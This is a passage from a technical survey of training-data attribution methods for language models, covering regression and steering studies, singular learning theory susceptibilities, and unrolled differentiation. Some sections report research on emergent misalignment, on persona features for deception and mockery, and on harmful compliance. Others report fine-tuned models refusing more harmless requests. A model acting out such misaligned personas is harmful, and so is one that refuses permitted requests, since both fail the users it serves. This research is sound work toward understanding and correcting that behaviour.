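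These experiments support a data claim about groups of fine-tuning examples. They are weaker evidence about the direction, because a good enough reader could pick out many of the harmful examples without looking inside the model. Xiao and Aranguri compared their method with this kind of reading when they traced OLMo 2's compliance with harmful requests. Their method resembles projection difference. For each pair of preferred and rejected answers, they subtracted the average activations on the rejected answer from those on the preferred one, then compared the result with a direction for the unwanted behaviour. They also ranked the pairs by comparing gradients, and by having a language model rate each answer's toxicity. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after retraining, which was 7.63 when they removed nothing.

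| Ranking method | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 |
| Gradient comparison | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 |
| Direction | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 |
| Toxicity rating | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 |

The direction worked best only for the largest removal, and rating the text worked better for the smallest. The direction had a clearer advantage in cost, at about $30 to rank the whole dataset, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the ratings. The strongest repair, swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the top 30,000 pairs, lowered the rate to 1.66 percent. Swapping them in 30,000 random pairs lowered it to 4.96 percent, so part of the improvement did not depend on finding the right pairs.

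### Directions that predict a behaviour without producing it

Researchers can test whether a direction affects behaviour by steering, which means adding the direction to the activations or removing it while the model runs. Xiao and Aranguri added their direction to the version of OLMo 2 from before the faulty training stage. The rate of harmful responses to requests with an added formatting instruction rose from zero to 29 percent, but changed little for the same requests without the instruction. Adding the direction is therefore enough to produce behaviour very similar to what they traced.

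Many directions that look just as relevant fail this test. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared misaligned and harmless fine-tuned versions of four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They found the SAE features whose activity differed most between the versions and chose 126 whose descriptions suggested a link with misalignment, such as deception or mockery. Steering with these features produced coherent misaligned answers for only 25 of them. The size of the change in a feature's activity did not predict how well steering with it worked.

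The selected features still produced misalignment far more often than random features from the same pool, which almost never did. The strongest feature, in Gemma 3 27B, led to misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning on misaligned data. But using one of the other 101 features as an attribution target would have meant ranking training examples by their effect on a feature that had not been shown to affect the behaviour.

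Vetter and colleagues then looked for texts that might have produced the effective features. They ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated a feature, much the same calculation as vector filter. The top documents included stories about villains and accounts of domination and abuse. Fine-tuning on the top 1,000 documents for a feature made that feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the ranking predicted the effect on the target feature.

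Scores based on the feature alone did not predict the effect on behaviour. Models trained on the raw documents mostly began to write like web pages. For three features, the researchers also turned documents into answers to matching questions, keeping the human author's content and tone. The misalignment rate never exceeded 4.6 percent, and at that level a third of the answers were incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, the rate in Gemma 3 reached 10.4 percent, with far fewer incoherent answers. New pairs inspired by random documents reached only 4.0 percent. The subject matter evidently contributed, but so did the format or the machine-written style, and the scores did not reflect this.

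Training examples that make a model use a concept more may not be the ones that taught it the concept. The persona features existed before the misaligned fine-tuning, which mostly made them more active. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings are correlational and do not establish which pretraining documents gave rise to the features. It may be hard to show that any small set of texts did. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023), an early attempt to trace concept directions to their sources, found no small subset of examples that was critical to learning a concept. Similarly, most induction heads still formed after researchers removed the texts ranked highest for them.

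To test whether fine-tuning examples produce a trait through a concept's direction, researchers could hold the concept's strength constant during training. If the top-ranked examples still produced the trait, their effect would not depend on that direction.

### Using a regression as the target

Habibi and colleagues assume that a behaviour depends on many concepts at once. They studied refusal in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and chose layer 10, where intervening on a single direction had the most reliable effect on whether the model refused. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features at that layer and kept the 75 whose average activity differed most clearly between harmful and harmless prompts.

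They then fitted a ridge regression, which predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of inputs while penalising large weights. Let $X$ contain the activity of the 75 features on each of several thousand prompts. Let $Y$ contain the log-probability that the model's reply begins with "I can't", an opening that covers about 88 percent of its refusals. The coefficients are

$$W = U^{-1}X^{\top}Y, \qquad U = X^{\top}X+\lambda I.$$

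A higher coefficient means that the feature predicts refusal more strongly. These coefficients are the target of the attribution. For each of 200 fine-tuning pairs, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half helpful answers to harmless ones, the researchers took one gradient step on that pair alone. They measured how the step changed the features ($\Delta X$) and the log-probability of refusal ($\Delta Y$) on the evaluation prompts, and calculated the resulting change in the coefficients:

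$$\Delta W \approx \underbrace{U^{-1}\big[\Delta X^{\top}(Y-XW)-X^{\top}\Delta X\,W\big]}_{\text{changed features}}+\underbrace{U^{-1}X^{\top}\Delta Y}_{\text{changed outputs}}$$

Here $Y-XW$ is the regression's error on each prompt. To illustrate the two parts, suppose the regression has one feature and one prompt, with a feature activity of 2 and a log-probability of refusal of −6. Without the penalty, the coefficient is −6/2 = −3. If a training step raises the log-probability to −5.4, the coefficient rises to −2.7 through changed outputs. If the step instead raises the activity to 2.2 and leaves the log-probability unchanged, the coefficient rises to about −2.73 through changed features.

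In the second case the feature appears to have become more favourable to refusal, although the model is no more likely to refuse. This happens because log-probabilities are never positive and the regression has no constant term, so the coefficients must produce the entire negative total. The same constraint may also help explain why most of the largest coefficients are negative, even for features that respond to harmful content. Habibi and colleagues attribute these negative values partly to features with several unrelated meanings and partly to real gaps in the model's refusals. They have some evidence of such gaps. The model refused only 32 percent of the 50 prompts that most activated a feature for generalisations about religious and ethnic groups, compared with a baseline of 42.9 percent.

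All 200 pairs moved that feature's coefficient towards refusal, and the refusal pairs moved it furthest. The split suggests this was because the refusal pairs raised the log-probability of refusing more, since both kinds of pair changed the feature's activity by similar amounts. Individual pairs also affected features for other subjects. Training the model to refuse a request for a story about killing a warthog moved a feature for violent scenes towards refusal, as expected, but it also moved the feature for religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and one for copyright questions towards compliance.

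To rank whole pairs, Habibi and colleagues multiply each coefficient's change by its current value and add up the results. A positive total means that the pair reinforces the regression's existing pattern, not necessarily that it encourages refusal. For example, moving a coefficient from −3 to −2.7 favours refusal but contributes −0.9 (0.3 × −3) to the score.

### How well the regression describes the model

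These attributions can only be as informative as the regression, which predicts refusals rather poorly. The table compares the regression's accuracy on held-out prompts with the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

| Evaluation prompts | Accuracy of the regression | Accuracy of always guessing the same |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless | 69.6% | 68.0% |
| Harmful only, natural proportions | 67.3% | 62.6% |
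| Harmful only, half refused | 63.9% | 50.0% |

On the mixed set, the advantage is about 16 prompts in 1,000, which could be chance. The balanced set gives better evidence that the features carry information about refusal, but the regression still gets more than a third of those cases wrong. If a training pair changes refusal through anything outside the 75 features, the effect may show up in the output, but the method cannot identify the mechanism.

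A coefficient also does not show that the model uses a feature. In most of the regressions, the largest positive coefficient belonged to a feature for general informational requests, even though that feature on its own is associated with fewer refusals. Habibi and colleagues interpret this as the regression correcting for its other terms. The interventions that led them to layer 10 tested a single direction, not each of the 75 features. Unlike heads or weights, which are parts of the model and can be ablated, the coefficients exist only in the regression and depend on the prompts used to fit it. When Habibi and colleagues fitted the regression to three different samples of 2,000 harmful prompts, the overlap between any two samples' five largest coefficients ranged from 25 to 67 percent.

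The scores might still help developers choose better training data. Habibi and colleagues tested this by removing pairs that seemed to teach the wrong lesson and fine-tuning again. An automatic rule removed 86 pairs. In a separate run, two researchers reviewed 48 refusal pairs flagged by the scores. They removed 34 because none of the ten most affected features was both relevant to the request and moving in the right direction. A language model then judged replies to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts.

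| Model | Accuracy | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 85.0% | 74 | 4 |
| All 200 pairs | 79.5% | 97 | 38 |
| Automatic removal | 80.0% | 96 | 36 |
| Removal after human review | 84.0% | 96 | 28 |

Human review raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on all the pairs, while the automatic rule raised it by 0.5. On a second measure, based on the probability of "I can't" over 5,000 prompts, human review gave a 2.4-point gain and the automatic rule gave none. By the judge's count, even the best fine-tuned model was slightly less accurate overall than the original model, though it refused many more harmful requests.

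The gain comes almost entirely from refusing fewer harmless requests. All 34 pairs removed after review were refusals, which left 66 refusals and 100 helpful answers, while the automatic rule left a more even 53 and 61. A simpler explanation for the gain is therefore that removing any 34 refusals might have made the model less inclined to refuse. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they need a comparison with random removals matched for size and type, more than one training run, and evaluation prompts not used in the selection.

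## Measuring how each component responds to shifts in the data

Researchers at Timaeus have developed another method that needs no known circuit, but it works on components of the network instead of a concept direction or a regression. They estimate how each attention head would respond if a particular kind of text became slightly more common in the training data, then look for heads that respond similarly.

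The method builds on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many different weights give the same predictions. Neural networks are such models, so the Hessian in the influence formula has no inverse, and the method uses sampling to avoid needing one.

### Sampling weights near the trained model

The researchers generate many slightly altered copies of the trained model and check which losses rise and fall together across the copies. They draw the copies from this distribution:

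$$p(w) \propto \exp\Big(-n\beta L_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $w^*$ is the vector of trained weights and $L_n$ is the average loss on $n$ examples. A larger $n\beta$ makes high-loss copies rarer, and a larger $\gamma$ keeps the copies closer to the trained model. In Bayesian statistics, this kind of distribution is called a posterior, and it describes which weights remain plausible given the data.

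To draw the copies, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t-\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\Big(n\beta\,\nabla L_B(w_t)+\gamma(w_t-w^*)\Big)+\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi_t$$

Each step moves the weights to reduce the loss on a random batch $B$, pulls them back towards $w^*$, and adds random noise $\xi_t$. The weights vary widely in flat directions and only a little in steep ones, so their spread gives the same information as the inverse curvature.

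Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, use these copies to score training examples. The influence of example $z_i$ on a quantity $f$, such as the log-probability of a query's completion, is

$$\text{BIF}(z_i,f) = -\operatorname{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\,f(w)\big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on the example. The score is positive if the copies that do better on the example also tend to give the completion a higher probability.

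In the two-weight model from the derivation of influence scores, the curvature was 10 along one weight and 1 along the other. With $n\beta = 1$ and no pull towards $w^*$, the sampled weights have variances of 0.1 and 1. The prediction is the sum of the two weights, so its variance is 1.1, and its covariance with the example's loss is −1.1. The Bayesian score is therefore 1.1, the same as the score from the inverse curvature. More generally, Kreer and colleagues prove that the leading term of their score is the damped influence function. The remaining terms depend on features of the loss that a single curvature matrix does not describe.

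It is not yet clear whether these extra terms improve the scores for language models. On a small image dataset, the method predicted the losses of retrained models about as well as EK-FAC. It did worse in a fine-tuning test on Pythia-14M, which Kreer and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of sampling in language models. The method's main advantage is speed when there are few texts to score. With 400 training sequences and 18 queries, it was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models, because EK-FAC has to estimate the curvature first, which is worth the time only when there are many queries.

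Sampling also gives the influence between every pair of tokens in one pass. In Pythia-2.8B, the loss on "She" varied closely with the loss on the French "elle", and the loss on "3" varied with the loss on "three".

### The susceptibility of a head to a token

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, replaced the query with a property of a component. They hold every weight outside component $C$ at its trained value, let the weights inside it vary, and measure how far the loss on ordinary text rises:

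$$\phi_C(w) = L(w)-L(w^*)$$

The susceptibility of $C$ to token $y$ in context $x$ is then

$$\chi^C_{xy} = -\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi_C(w),\;\ell_{xy}(w)-L(w)\big],$$

where $\ell_{xy}$ is the loss on that token. Bayesian influence functions are a special case of the same idea, with the loss on a query in place of $\phi_C$.

This covariance measures how strongly the average of $\phi_C$ responds when the training data shift towards the token. If they shift by a small fraction $h$, the loss becomes $L + h(\ell_{xy}-L)$. The probability of each copy changes by a factor proportional to $\exp(-n\beta h(\ell_{xy}-L))$, so copies that do unusually badly on the token become rarer. To first order, the average of $\phi_C$ changes by $n\beta h\,\chi^C_{xy}$. Researchers can therefore estimate the response to any token from the existing copies, without retraining the model or drawing new copies.

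For example, suppose a head has a single weight, with $n\beta = 1$ and no pull towards its trained value. Along this weight, the average loss has a curvature of 1 and the loss on one token has a curvature of 3. The susceptibility for this token is −1, because counting the token more heavily increases the curvature of the average loss, so the weight varies less and $\phi_C$ falls on average. A token that does not depend on the head has a susceptibility of +0.5, because counting it more heavily reduces the curvature. Influence scores depend on slopes, but the slope of a token's loss has no effect on the susceptibility here, since the weight is equally likely to lie above or below its trained value.

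Baker and colleagues chose $\phi_C$ because of its connection to the local learning coefficient, a measure of how many directions in the weights the data constrain. The standard estimate, here with only the component's weights varying, is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\big).$$

A direction in which the loss curves upwards contributes ½ to the coefficient however steep the curve is, because the weights vary less where the loss is steeper, and a flat direction contributes nothing. A low coefficient therefore means the weights can change in many ways without making the model worse. Baker and colleagues describe the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of this coefficient. This description is only approximate, because $\phi_C$ still measures loss on the original data after the shift.

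The estimation has three steps:

1. Run SGLD on the head's weights, starting from the trained model and holding all other weights fixed.
2. For each saved copy, calculate the average loss on ordinary text and the loss on every token of interest.
3. Calculate the covariance between the two across the copies.

For individual tokens, Baker and colleagues used four runs of 100 copies per head. Each head needs its own copies, which all the tokens share. In practice, the estimate takes the token's average excess loss from a separate run in which all the model's weights vary, so it is not a pure covariance over these copies. That average is the same for every head, so it adds a shared pattern to their scores.

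Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average score and interpret the sign of the remainder. They say the head "expresses" a token if the value is negative and "suppresses" it if the value is positive. The second interpretation is doubtful because, in the one-weight example, the token with a susceptibility of +0.5 depends on the head less than the average token does, but the head does not suppress it. The researchers also made a preliminary comparison with neurons that other groups had found to suppress particular tokens, and found no simple relation.

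### Pairing patterns in text with groups of heads

The susceptibilities form a matrix with one row per head and one column per token in context. Singular value decomposition splits it into pairs:

$$\chi = \sum_\alpha \sigma_\alpha\,u_\alpha v_\alpha^{\top}$$

Each $v_\alpha$ is a pattern across tokens. If the training data shift along $v_\alpha$, the heads respond along $u_\alpha$ with strength $\sigma_\alpha$.

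Baker and colleagues applied this to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight attention heads each, and no MLP layers. They sampled 20,000 tokens from each of several kinds of text, including code, patents and emails, and analysed the two layers separately.

| Pair | Share of variance, first and second layer | Contrast among tokens | Heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.3% and 99.1% | Word endings, repeated sequences and closing brackets against word starts and spaces | All respond alike |
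| 2 | 1.8% and 0.4% | Word endings against repeated sequences | The induction circuit against all other heads |
| 3 | 0.7% and 0.1% | Mainly closing brackets | Five heads, three of them already known to predict closing brackets |

In the second pair, the heads on one side were exactly the five that earlier research had assigned to the induction circuit. Two were induction heads, and the other three were first-layer heads that supply their input. The same separation appeared in all four models that Baker and colleagues trained from different random starts. The method used no information about which heads belonged to the circuit, so this is good evidence that susceptibilities can pick out a group of heads that work together.

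However, the circuit accounts for less than 2 percent of the variance in either layer. Part of the dominant first pair may come from the shared term in the estimate. Researchers recognised the second pair because they already knew the circuit, so a similarly small pair in an unfamiliar model would be harder to interpret.

Susceptibilities also differ from the results of ablation. For the two heads and two kinds of text they compared, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss when they zeroed the head. They see this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information. But it also means that a strong susceptibility cannot replace ablation as evidence that the model needs a head to predict a token.

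### Clusters of tokens in larger models

In larger models, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, grouped tokens by their whole set of responses. They first gave a theoretical reason to expect such groups. A token can follow its context for several reasons, such as grammar or the syntax of a programming language, and its susceptibility is a weighted sum of the model's responses to each:

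$$\chi_{xy} = \sum_{\alpha,\beta}s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)\,\chi_{\alpha\beta}-\bar\chi$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ label patterns in the contexts and continuations. The coefficient $s_{\alpha\beta}(xy)$ measures how much a pair of patterns accounts for $y$ following $x$, $\chi_{\alpha\beta}$ is the model's response to that pair, and $\bar\chi$ is a constant. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should therefore have similar susceptibilities. Nobody can calculate the patterns directly, because that would require the full probability distribution of language, so linking a cluster to a particular pattern remains a hypothesis.

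Gordon and colleagues measured how Pythia-14M responded to 780,000 tokens in context. They linked each token to its nearest neighbours, searched for groups with few links to the rest, and found 510 clusters. The clusters often separated identical tokens by their function. For example, an asterisk used for multiplication was in a different cluster from one used for italics. Other clusters combined different tokens with the same function, such as the letters h, u and y used as variables after a multiplication sign.

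They then compared the clusters with SAE features in Pythia-70M, because no suitable autoencoder existed for the smaller model. A feature matched a cluster if it was unusually active on the relevant token in at least 80 percent of the contexts they checked. About half of the clusters (259 of 510) had a match. Nearly all the matching features were unusually active on fewer than 5 percent of tokens from other clusters.

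Two different methods therefore find some of the same structure. But many clusters consist of a single token, such as an opening bracket in one kind of text, so a feature that simply responds to that token could match the cluster. Gordon and colleagues caution against reading too much into the rate, because they assign each token to only one cluster, whereas several SAE features usually respond to it at once.

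To check whether the shape of the loss matters, they repeated the analysis with copies made by adding random noise to the weights. This gave only 288 clusters and no longer separated opening and closing quotation marks. Pythia models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters gave 241 to 358 clusters, although the tokens in the original 510 clusters still tended to stay together. They suggest that sampling is harder in larger models and that responses to more patterns may blur the clusters.

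These clusters are a better description of the text than of the network. Each cluster has a set of responses across the heads, but Gordon and colleagues did not ablate the heads that responded most, so the clusters do not show which heads the model uses.

### Choosing data to strengthen or prevent a circuit

Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, run the calculation in reverse. They choose the change they want in the heads and solve for the training data that should produce it. Let $\mu$ contain the average of $\phi_C$ for every head, and let $dh$ contain a small change in the weight of every token. Ignoring a constant factor,

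$$d\mu = \chi\,dh, \qquad dh_{\text{opt}} = \chi^{\dagger}\,d\mu_{\text{target}}.$$

The pseudo-inverse $\chi^{\dagger}$ gives the smallest change in the data that produces the target. If the target is one of the groups of heads, $u_\alpha$, this change is $v_\alpha/\sigma_\alpha$, the group's paired text pattern divided by the strength of the link. Changing the induction circuit should therefore require reweighting the tokens in the second pair.

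To test this, they measured susceptibilities in the original 3-million-parameter model and scored each training token by how strongly it belonged to the induction side of the second pair. They then trained new models in which the loss on the highest-scoring tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual. Tokens with intermediate scores received intermediate weights. They trained four models per setting, each for up to about 20,000 steps.

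With zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form, and previous-token heads were weaker. Double and quadruple weight made the circuit form sooner and raised the induction heads' final prefix-matching scores. Models trained at normal weight usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those trained at quadruple weight often had three.

The reweighting had side effects. Loss on the original data was lowest with normal weights and highest with zero weight, as expected when training doesn't reward a model for learning a common pattern. With zero weight, the heads' responses to word endings and numbers also changed somewhat.

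These experiments show that the selected tokens affect whether the circuit forms. They are weaker evidence that researchers need susceptibilities to find those tokens, because a simple search for repeated pairs of tokens would probably find many of them. Wang and Murfet did not compare their method with such a search, or with giving zero weight to the same number of random tokens. Measuring the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

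### Why removing whole texts had a smaller effect

When Chen and colleagues removed whole sequences from Pythia's training data, most heads still formed, but later. Giving individual tokens zero weight instead nearly prevented these heads from forming.

The most likely reason is that repetition occurs in almost every text. Suppose one text in ten is highly repetitive and contains 300 tokens that a model could predict by copying, while the other nine contain 50 each. Dropping the repetitive text removes 300 of the 750 copyable tokens, or 40 percent. Zeroing the copyable tokens removes all 750, even though the model still reads every text. This would also explain why excluding copyable tokens from the loss had a lasting effect in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*.

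The two experiments also differed in other ways. Wang and Murfet's model had no MLP layers. They applied the token weights throughout training, while Chen and colleagues removed texts from at most the first 2,000 steps. Applying both kinds of removal to the same model for the same period would show how much of the difference comes from selecting tokens instead of texts.

### Steering a model towards one of two algorithms

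Wang and Murfet's second experiment used small transformers that classify strings of brackets as correctly or incorrectly nested. The training data excluded every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, such as "())(". A model can therefore get every training example right by either checking the nesting or just counting brackets. Testing it on the omitted strings shows which algorithm it learned, because a model that checks nesting rejects them and scores close to 1, while one that counts accepts them and scores close to 0.

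Singular learning theory predicts which algorithm a Bayesian learner should prefer. For two solutions $A$ and $B$ with the same training loss, the approximate odds are

$$\frac{p(A)}{p(B)} \approx n^{\lambda_B-\lambda_A},$$

where $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient and $n$ the number of examples. The learner prefers the solution with the lower coefficient. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for training strings that would raise the coefficient of one algorithm more than that of the other.

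Wang and Murfet measured the whole-model susceptibility of 1,024 strings and compared the three models that most clearly checked nesting with the three that most clearly counted. The strings that should raise the coefficient for nesting were typically correct apart from two extra closing brackets, such as "(())))". Those that should raise it for counting had two brackets too many of one kind and tended to close brackets before opening them, such as ")))(". They called these types "almost nested" and "almost equal", generated more of each, and used them to replace some of the incorrect strings in the training data. They then trained 100 models on each dataset.

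| Training data | Change in the local learning coefficient | Mean accuracy on the omitted strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Fell for both, but much more for nesting | 0.497 |

The first change worked as planned, and all 100 models learned to count. The second also moved models in the intended direction, but the added strings did this by making nesting simpler, when they were meant to make counting more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that this change was too large for a method that assumes very small shifts in the data.

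This is a more demanding test than the one on induction heads, because both algorithms classify all the added strings correctly and the strings do not obviously favour either. However, the researchers did not use the weights given by the formula. They read the highest-scoring strings, described two types, and set aside some strings with equally extreme scores that they could not interpret. The experiment therefore tests hypotheses drawn from the susceptibilities. Adding another type of nearly correct string would have shown how much the result depended on which strings were chosen.

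### Whether training behaves like Bayesian sampling

Developers train language models by following gradients from one random start, rather than by drawing from a posterior. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes the usual workaround, which treats the neighbourhood of each point along the training run as its own small Bayesian model. Measuring a head's responses in that neighbourhood requires only that the nearby loss reflects the model's internal structure, but predicting the result of retraining requires the stronger assumption that gradient descent tends to find the solutions a Bayesian learner would prefer.

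Wang and Murfet call this stronger assumption a hypothesis and present their successful interventions as further evidence for it. The induction result is weak evidence, because almost any theory of learning predicts that a model will not learn to copy if its training does not reward copying. The original bracket models even give some reason for doubt. If one algorithm's coefficient is lower by 1, the formula favours that algorithm by odds of about $n$ to one, where $n$ is the number of training strings, in this case 200,000. Unless the two coefficients were almost equal, nearly all the models should have learned the same algorithm, but they were divided between the two. Earlier research on this task also found that the random starting weights affect the outcome.

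The sampling is also open to doubt. *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which extends susceptibilities to reward models, cites a proof that the estimates converge to the correct values as $n\beta$ grows without limit and $\beta$ shrinks to zero. The language-model experiments, however, used $n\beta$ values between 3 and 30.

Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found that SGLD with standard settings moved each weight in Pythia-1B by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the copies no longer represented the trained model. Increasing the pull towards the trained weights enough to preserve the predictions produced copies that reflected little except that pull.

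Ji and colleagues instead confined the samples to a region where the predictions stayed nearly the same, then compared estimates of the local learning coefficient for all 144 attention heads and MLP layers with the effects of ablating them. On artificial bracket strings, the rank correlation was 0.64, so ablating components with higher coefficients tended to have larger effects. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Beyond ordinary curvature, the wide-ranging SGLD samples mostly measured a trend common to all the components, which did not indicate what any one of them did. Ji and colleagues did not test susceptibilities, but these depend on the same kind of sampling.

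Measuring susceptibilities in a larger model is feasible. Baker and colleagues estimate that it would cost about $5,000 to measure them for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4B at one point in training. Using susceptibilities to choose training data costs much more, because it requires scores for a large share of the tokens in the corpus. Wang and Murfet propose training a second model to predict the scores, or reweighting the data only during the short periods when a circuit is forming.

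## Following examples and circuits through the training run

Influence scores and susceptibilities describe a model at one checkpoint, a copy of its weights saved during training. A score computed at the end of training can miss a text that helped build a circuit early on, so researchers have to trace an example's effect from step to step to learn when it mattered.

### Summing gradient comparisons over checkpoints

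Pruthi and colleagues introduced the simplest such method, TracIn, in 2020. A plain gradient step on example $z$ moves the weights by $-\eta\nabla L(z,\theta)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Multiplying this movement by the query's gradient gives the approximate change in the query's log-probability $f$. TracIn adds up these changes over a set of saved checkpoints $t$:

$$I_{\text{TracIn}}(z) = -\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla f(\theta_t)^{\top}\,\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

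Researchers need to store only the checkpoints, and the formula has no curvature term. But it counts only the immediate effect of each training step and leaves out how later steps changed that effect.

Suppose a model has a single weight, which is also its output. The weight starts at 0, and each training step moves it half the remaining distance to its target of 1. Example A moves it from 0 to 0.5, then example B moves it to 0.75. TracIn gives A a score of 0.5 and B a score of 0.25. But if training had skipped A, B would have moved the weight from 0 to 0.5. Removing A therefore lowers the final output by only 0.25, half its score.

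### Differentiating through the training steps

Unrolled differentiation corrects this error by treating the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiating its result. Give example $z$ a weight of $1+\epsilon$ wherever it appears. For plain gradient descent with $B$ examples per batch, the final weights then shift at the rate

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{d\epsilon} = -\sum_{k}\frac{\eta_k}{B}\Big[\prod_{j>k}(I-\eta_jH_j)\Big]\nabla L(z,\theta_k).$$

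The sum covers the steps $k$ whose batch contained $z$, and $H_j$ is the curvature of the loss on batch $j$. The bracketed term applies the effect of every later step to the shift made at step $k$. In the one-weight model, B's step halves the shift from A's step, so A's credit falls from 0.5 to the correct 0.25. Multiplying the final shift by the query's gradient gives the score.

This formula does not assume that training reached a minimum, and it accounts for the order of the examples. However, it requires storing the weights from every step after the example appeared. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reduced this to a handful of checkpoints with a method called SOURCE. As Wang and colleagues explain, SOURCE divides the run into segments and assumes that the gradients and curvature are independent and keep the same statistics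 within each segment.

These assumptions turn the long product into a geometric series. Along one direction with curvature $h$, an example with average gradient $g$ shifts the weights over a segment of $K$ steps in proportion to

$$-g\,\frac{1-(1-\eta h)^K}{h}.$$

Later segments shrink this shift further. If the segment is long enough, the fraction approaches $1/h$, and the result matches the ordinary influence function. In the two-weight model used to derive influence scores, the curvatures of 10 and 1 gave factors of 0.1 and 1. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, the factors are 0.1 and 0.63, because the flatter direction has not yet converged. For a curvature of 0.01, the factor is about 1 instead of 100. A limited number of steps therefore reduces movement in flat directions, much as damping does in the usual formula.

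In their experiments with SOURCE, Bae, Lin and colleagues used six checkpoints and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. They tested the method on tasks from regression to language modelling by retraining models on random subsets of the data. SOURCE predicted the results better than existing methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. Handling several stages is useful for language models because SOURCE can treat fine-tuning as a later segment of training. Bao and colleagues' two-stage formula instead has to assume that fine-tuning pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values.

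Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculated the unrolled derivative exactly. Their method works backwards through training:

1. Train the model, then calculate the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final weights.
2. Recover the weights, optimiser state and batch from the step before.
3. Calculate how much each example in that batch affected the query through that step.
4. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the earlier weights and optimiser state, then go back another step.
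5. On reaching the start, add up each example's contributions.

To save memory, the program keeps only a few states and recomputes the others as needed. The number it keeps grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. EK-FAC's curvature estimate, by contrast, can be reused for any number of queries.

MAGIC's predictions were close to perfect when researchers removed a small part of the training data. After they removed a random 1 percent, the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B fine-tuned on about 300,000 instruction examples, it was 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK (which approximates the model as linear around its final weights) did no better than chance. MAGIC became less accurate as the share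 of removed data rose towards 20 percent, because its score is a linear extrapolation.

Unlike the retraining tests of other methods, Ilyas and Engstrom's tests fixed the random starting weights and the order of the data, so they predicted how one particular run would have turned out. This eliminates the noise between runs that makes ordinary retraining tests take so much compute. It also puts EK-FAC at a disadvantage in the comparison, because EK-FAC doesn't use the details of a particular run.

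Nobody appears to have applied the method to the pretraining of a large language model. The Gemma test trained only a small set of added weights. The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles the effect of that change. Many standard training set-ups are not smooth, and finding a smooth version can take work. One workaround is to start the calculation a few hundred steps into training, but the earliest examples then receive no score. Those examples could include some of the texts that build a previous-token head.

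The third step of the calculation is a sum over weights, so researchers could split each contribution by attention head or layer as well as by training step. Ilyas and Engstrom report only the totals. Such a split would show which component an example changed first, although later training steps could spread the effect to other components.

### Splitting a prediction by example, step and weight

Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, do report all three. They start from the fact that a model's final output equals its output before training plus the changes made at every step. With $f(\theta)$ now standing for any output of the model, the decomposition is

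$$f(\theta_N) = f(\theta_0) - \sum_{s}\sum_{i}\bar g_{s,i}\Big(\sum_z u_{s,i}(z) + r_{s,i}\Big).$$

Here $u_{s,i}(z)$ is the amount by which example $z$ lowered weight $i$ at step $s$, and $r_{s,i}$ is the amount due to weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. The factor $\bar g_{s,i}$ is the output's gradient with respect to that weight, averaged along the straight line from the weights before the step to the weights after it. Averaging makes the result exact, whereas TracIn uses the gradient at a single point.

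The formula covers AdamW, the optimiser used to train many language models. AdamW keeps a running average of past gradients, so an example also receives some credit for updates after the step that used it. AdamW also scales each weight's update by the size of recent gradients, but the formula treats this scale as fixed and does not attribute it to the examples that set it.

A program can only approximate the average gradient by sampling points along the line. With 100 points per step, the sum reproduced every classification made by two small image models and a one-layer transformer. With 10 points, it matched only 75 percent of the transformer's answers.

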